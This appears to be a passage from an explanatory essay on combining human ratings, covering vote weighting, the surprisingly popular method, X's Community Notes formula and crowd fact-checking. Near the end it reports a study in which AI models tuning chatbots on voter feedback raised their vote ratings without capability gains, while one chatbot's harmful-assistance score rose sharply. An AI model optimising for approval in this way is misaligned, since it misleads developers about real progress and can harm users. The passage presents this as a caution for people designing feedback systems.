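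The weights follow from Bayes' rule. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the expert's vote makes one answer 9 times as likely as the other, and each weaker vote makes the other answer 1.5 times as likely. When errors are independent, these factors multiply, so the five weaker votes together contribute a factor of about 7.6. The odds are then 9 to 7.6 in favor of the expert's answer, which gives it only a 54% chance of being right. Taking logarithms turns the factors into weights that can be added. A rater who does no better than chance gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

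Weighting votes by ability can give the right answer when a simple majority would give the wrong one. In an earlier example, 10 of 101 voters were right 90% of the time and the rest only 40%, because the wrong answer sounded better, and the majority was right about 14% of the time. Suppose the developer sets the weights from other questions, on which the 10 are usually right 90% of the time and the rest 60%, and doesn't realise that this question is misleading. The weighted vote is still right about 95% of the time.

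Usually nobody has a list of correct answers from which to measure ability. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the raters' abilities and the correct answers together. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes a simple version, called "one-coin", in which each rater has a single probability of being right. It works like this:

1. Take the majority's choice as the provisional answer to each question.
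2. Estimate each rater's ability from how often they match the provisional answers.
3. Weight the votes by ability and recalculate how probable each answer is.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

The full version estimates a table for each rater of how often they give each response for each true answer. This can identify a rater who never calls a safe answer dangerous but often misses dangerous ones.

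The method needs several people to judge the same items and each person to judge many of them. An organization that pays raters can arrange this, but Arena mostly can't because its visitors write their own prompts and few of them vote often.

Dawid and Skene's method fails when a majority shares an error, because it infers raters' ability from how often they agree with one another. Suppose ten raters judge 100 pairs of answers for accuracy. Three of them check the facts and seven don't. On 80 pairs the better answer is obvious and everyone picks it. On the other 20, the wrong answer sounds more confident, and all seven choose it. The majority's choices become the provisional answers, so the seven seem to be right every time and the three who checked only 80% of the time. The next round gives the seven more weight, and later rounds don't reverse this. A plain count would have shown a 7–3 split,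 whereas the weighted result gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) argues more generally that majority voting holds up better than this method when the method's assumptions are wrong.

The same weighting method would give the right result if the estimates of ability came from another source. If the developer checked a random sample of the pairs itself, it would find that the seven are right about 80% of the time and the three nearly always, say 99%. The seven would then have a combined weight of 9.7 and the three 13.8, so the three would outvote the seven on the difficult pairs.

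### Answers that are more popular than expected

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a method that needs no record of who has been right before. Everyone answers the question and predicts how other people will answer it. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

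Their main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes because Philadelphia is the state's famous big city. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this tend to expect that others won't. People who say yes mostly expect everyone to agree. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore too high, and the method picks "no" because more people give that answer than predicted.

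Prelec and colleagues show why this works with a model of ideal voters. In the model, 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 67% say yes given that it isn't. Everyone knows both figures but not which one applies. A yes voter who is two-thirds sure of being right predicts a mixture of the two:

2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 67% ≈ 86%

A no voter who is five-sixths sure predicts just over 71%. The average prediction is 81%, and the actual vote is 67%.

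The same model can produce a matching set of votes on a question where the majority is right:

| Question | Vote for yes | Confidence of yes voters | Confidence of no voters | Average prediction for yes | Method's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | 67% | 67% | 83% | 81% | No |
| Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? | 67% | 67% | 83% | 42% | Yes |

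The two rows have identical votes and voter confidence but different correct answers, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence could get both right. The predictions provide the missing information.

In tests with real people on 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. In the general-knowledge test, people predicted a nearly even split on 81% of the questions, so their predictions could rarely change the result.

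Tests with art show the kind of error the surprisingly popular method can correct. Art professionals guessed whether modern artworks were worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but the majority vote was right only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and lowered their estimate accordingly, so the vote counted the same common knowledge many times. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by calling a work expensive once about a quarter of the panel did.

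The method works only if an answer attracts more votes when it is true than when it is false, and people can roughly predict the vote in each case. Some voters also need evidence that the others lack. If everybody misses an invented citation in a chatbot's answer, their predictions will match their votes and no answer will be surprisingly popular.

A false belief can also win if it is more common than people think. Suppose 8% of voters believe that a vaccine contains a tracking chip, but voters predict, on average, that only 4% do. That belief is then the surprisingly popular answer. The method assumes that unexpected support comes from private knowledge, but here it comes from a rumour whose reach people underestimated.

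A voting site could try the method on factual questions by asking visitors which answer is more accurate and what share of people would agree. Someone who had worked out the areas of the two cake pans might well expect others to get the answer wrong. The method would be useless for matters of taste, because having more admirers than expected doesn't make a poem better.

Voters could cheat by predicting a low share for the answer they want to win. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring rule called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards accurate predictions and gives higher scores for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the rule to training language models, notes that the incentive to be honest weakens when people already know how the population answers. A site that used the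 rule should therefore hide its running totals.

Ranking many models is harder because ten models have about 3.6 million possible orders, too many for anyone to predict what share of people would choose each order. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore compares simpler ways of asking, such as having people vote only for the top option.

### Agreement between opposed groups

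Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), is the best-known system that requires agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write short notes correcting or adding context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The programme began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), it chose which notes to display by simple majority until 28 February 2022, when it switched to this formula:

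predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note quality + rater position × note position

*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains the terms. A helpful rating counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. Leniency is a rater's tendency to call notes helpful whatever they contain. The positions are points on a single scale, which usually reflects political outlook. X infers them from the ratings, without asking volunteers for their politics. It searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings while staying small. X displays a note if its estimated quality is at least 0.4.

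One-sided support goes into the last term of the formula and leaves the note's quality low. Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and raters on the left have the position −1 and those on the right +1. These values reproduce the average ratings of two notes:

| Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right | Note position | Note quality | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
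| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

If 90 of 100 raters are on the left, the first note has an average rating of 0.9, and a simple average would rank it above the second. But its quality stays at 0.2, because the same values still reproduce every rating, and another thousand supporters from the left wouldn't raise it. So the formula does not require a balanced crowd, as long as both sides are present. In the real system, the preference for small numbers would shift these figures a little.

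*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, which found that 97% of the notes it examined were entirely accurate. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) lists several studies in which crowds were as accurate as experts.

The system's weakness is its low coverage. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025), a study of 1.8 million notes, found that only 11.5% were published. It also found that the most active 10% of contributors wrote 58% of the notes.

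*Fact-check?* (2026) shows where posts drop out. It covered 19,042 posts that X's chatbot, Grok, had been asked to check.

| Grok's verdict on the post | Volunteers wrote a critical note | X displayed one, if written | X displayed one, of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 25.4% | 27.5% | 7.0% |
| True | 10.0% | 15.5% | 1.6% |

Displaying every critical note would raise coverage of false posts from 7% to about 25%, but it would also put notes on 10% of the true ones. The formula only partly explains the low coverage, since nobody had written a critical note on three quarters of the false posts. Grok also makes mistakes, and 37.4% of the notes displayed on "true" posts concerned matters such as framing or outdated details without disputing the main claim.

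Other counts are similarly low. The Straits Times reported in *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that 93.1% of false claims about the November 2026 US midterm elections carried no note on X. Meta replaced its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that notes on Meta's Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

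Waiting for agreement delays publication. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that published notes appeared on average 65.7 hours after the post, though the typical delay may be shorter because a few very slow notes can raise the average. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before someone wrote the first note and, for the minority of notes that ever received a verdict, another 7.2 hours before they did. The delay matters because, according to research that Alimohammadi and colleagues cite, a note attached within 12 hours cuts reposts by about half, but one attached after 48 hours cuts them by less than 10%.

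The main objection is that agreement between opposed groups isn't the same as truth. Many people on both left and right believe that sugar makes children hyperactive, although controlled trials have found no such effect. A note repeating the myth could earn high ratings from both sides. The method can also fail when one side rejects a fact. DiResta (2026) writes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that it has become an article of faith in Donald Trump's movement that American elections are rigged. A correct note on that subject may never win enough support from both sides.

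The formula also measures only one kind of disagreement. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X keeps the positions on one scale to avoid overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns in the ratings for real differences. If that scale separates left from right, a mistake that Americans of all parties make about another country would count as broad agreement.

Good notes can also stay hidden when the claims they address are hard to check. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that as claims became harder to check, raters more often faulted the best note for missing key points, but were no more likely to call it incorrect or biased. Complicated falsehoods may therefore go uncorrected because they are hard to refute in a few lines.

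X also judges its volunteers partly by whether they agree with the outcome, so it shares the flaw in Dawid and Skene's method. Since September 2022, volunteers have gained or lost standing according to whether their ratings match each note's final verdict, and they need enough standing to write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after the change, and that those who remained moved towards the centre. Among 1,202 people active both before and after, the correlation between ratings and political alignment fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

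Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret the change as a sign that people started rating strategically to protect their standing. But Elon Musk bought the platform that October, and the volunteers and the posts they were judging could have changed for other reasons. The researchers found that established volunteers shifted more than newcomers, so new arrivals are unlikely to explain the whole effect. They propose weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are after the formula accounts for their position, so that someone can disagree consistently without losing influence.

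For AI feedback, the formula suits questions about political neutrality particularly well, because agreement between the two sides may be what the developer wants to measure. On a question about a drug dose, such agreement is only indirect evidence that an answer is correct.

### Recruited crowds and volunteers

Community Notes raters choose what to rate, but the participants in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) did not. The researchers paid 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk to judge the accuracy of news articles from the headline and opening sentences alone. Each person rated 20 articles drawn at random from 207 that Facebook's software had selected, mostly as potentially misleading or widely shared. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, and the researchers compared the fact-checkers' ratings with those of crowds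 balanced between Democrats and Republicans.

Small crowds did well. When people could see who had published the article, the average rating of 22 people correlated at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average, while the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62. This comparison slightly favors the crowd, because an average of three experts' ratings is less noisy than a single expert's rating and so easier to match. On a second measure that avoids this problem, a crowd of 26 rated a true article higher than one that wasn't true 86% of the time.

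People with more political knowledge agreed more with the fact-checkers, but a crowd of 26 drawn only from the more knowledgeable half did not do significantly better than a mixed one. The more knowledgeable raters did reach the same level of agreement with about half as many people. However, ten untrained raters cost about $0.90 per article, so adding people may be cheaper than finding more knowledgeable ones.

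Jennifer Allen and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to Birdwatch, where volunteers chose which tweets to evaluate. Allen and David Rand then studied Birdwatch with Cameron Martel in a 2022 paper. According to MIT Sloan, professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 tweets that volunteers had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed with the volunteers on 86% of them. That is a lenient standard, but the volunteers were clearly not flagging tweets at random.

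*Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* found that volunteers' politics affected which tweets they flagged. They were more likely to write critical notes on posts by supporters of the other party and to rate the other side's notes as unhelpful.

Correct flags can therefore add up to a misleading total. If 80 volunteers support one party and 20 support the other, and each correctly flags ten posts by the opposing side, the second party's supporters end up with 800 flagged posts and the first party's with 200, even if both sides post equally many falsehoods. Anyone who used the flags to compare the parties would conclude that one misleads four times as often. Assigning posts at random, as in the 2021 experiment, removes this error because raters can't pass over their own side's posts.

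The contrast between the two studies doesn't cleanly measure the effect of self-selection, because they also differ in other ways, such as one using headlines and the other tweets. Volunteers also have an advantage over randomly assigned raters, since people who care enough to look for falsehoods will find some that nobody would have thought to assign. A platform could use volunteers to find suspicious posts and a recruited, balanced crowd to judge them. An AI developer could similarly use thumbs-down clicks to choose which answers a separate crowd should examine.

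### Outside checks

No formula can correct an error that everyone in the crowd makes. Detecting such an error requires evidence from outside the crowd, such as an expert's judgement, a test with a known answer, or questions planted to check the raters.

Experts are slow and don't always agree. The fact-checkers in the 2021 experiment could spend up to half an hour on an article, compared with about 36 seconds for an ordinary rater. All three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49.3% of the time, and 8.7% of the time each chose a different one. They agreed less about political news than about other subjects. A developer that treats one expert's verdict as the truth will therefore count some reasonable judgements by raters as mistakes. Consulting several experts and recording where they differ would be better.

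Some answers can be checked without anyone's opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a solution to a mathematics problem with a single correct result is right. *RSI Arena* compared such tests with votes. Ten AI models each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and visitors voted on the chatbots. The vote ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the chatbots' progress on a range of capability tests, but the chatbot with the best score on a mathematics competition ranked eighth with voters.

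The AI models then received the votes on their own chatbots and had three more days to improve them. Eight of the ten chatbots did better with voters when compared with a fixed chatbot from NVIDIA, after adjustment for length and formatting. Their test results hardly changed, and the chatbots that gained most with voters weren't the ones that gained most on the tests, though ten chatbots are too few to rule out a moderate link between the two. A developer who had only the votes would have seen clear progress and might have assumed that the chatbots had become more capable. The developer would also have missed that one chatbot's score on a test of harmful assistance, where higher is worse, rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

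Trap questions test the raters rather than the models. In the second round of voting, visitors again passed nearly all the comparisons in which one answer was off-topic (161 of 167). But people who catch such obvious mismatches can still miss many factual errors, as Hosking and colleagues' raters did. A harder trap would put a realistic error, such as a wrong dose, in an otherwise good answer.

A developer can also use traps to set the ability weights if the traps resemble the real task. In the example with ten raters, all ten would get perfect scores on traps based only on the 80 easy pairs, so the seven careless raters would still be the majority. A developer also needs enough traps. Someone who is right 75% of the time has a 24% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. If that person got nine right and the developer treated 90% as their true accuracy, they would get twice the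 weight they should.

Most conversations contain little that anyone can check in this way, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found with PRISM. Even when there is a correct answer, a test may cover only part of what the user needs. A program can pass every test and be impossible for its owner to maintain, and a correct diagnosis can come with an explanation that the patient doesn't understand. If a developer trains a model only on what it can verify, the training won't penalize the model for getting worse at everything else.
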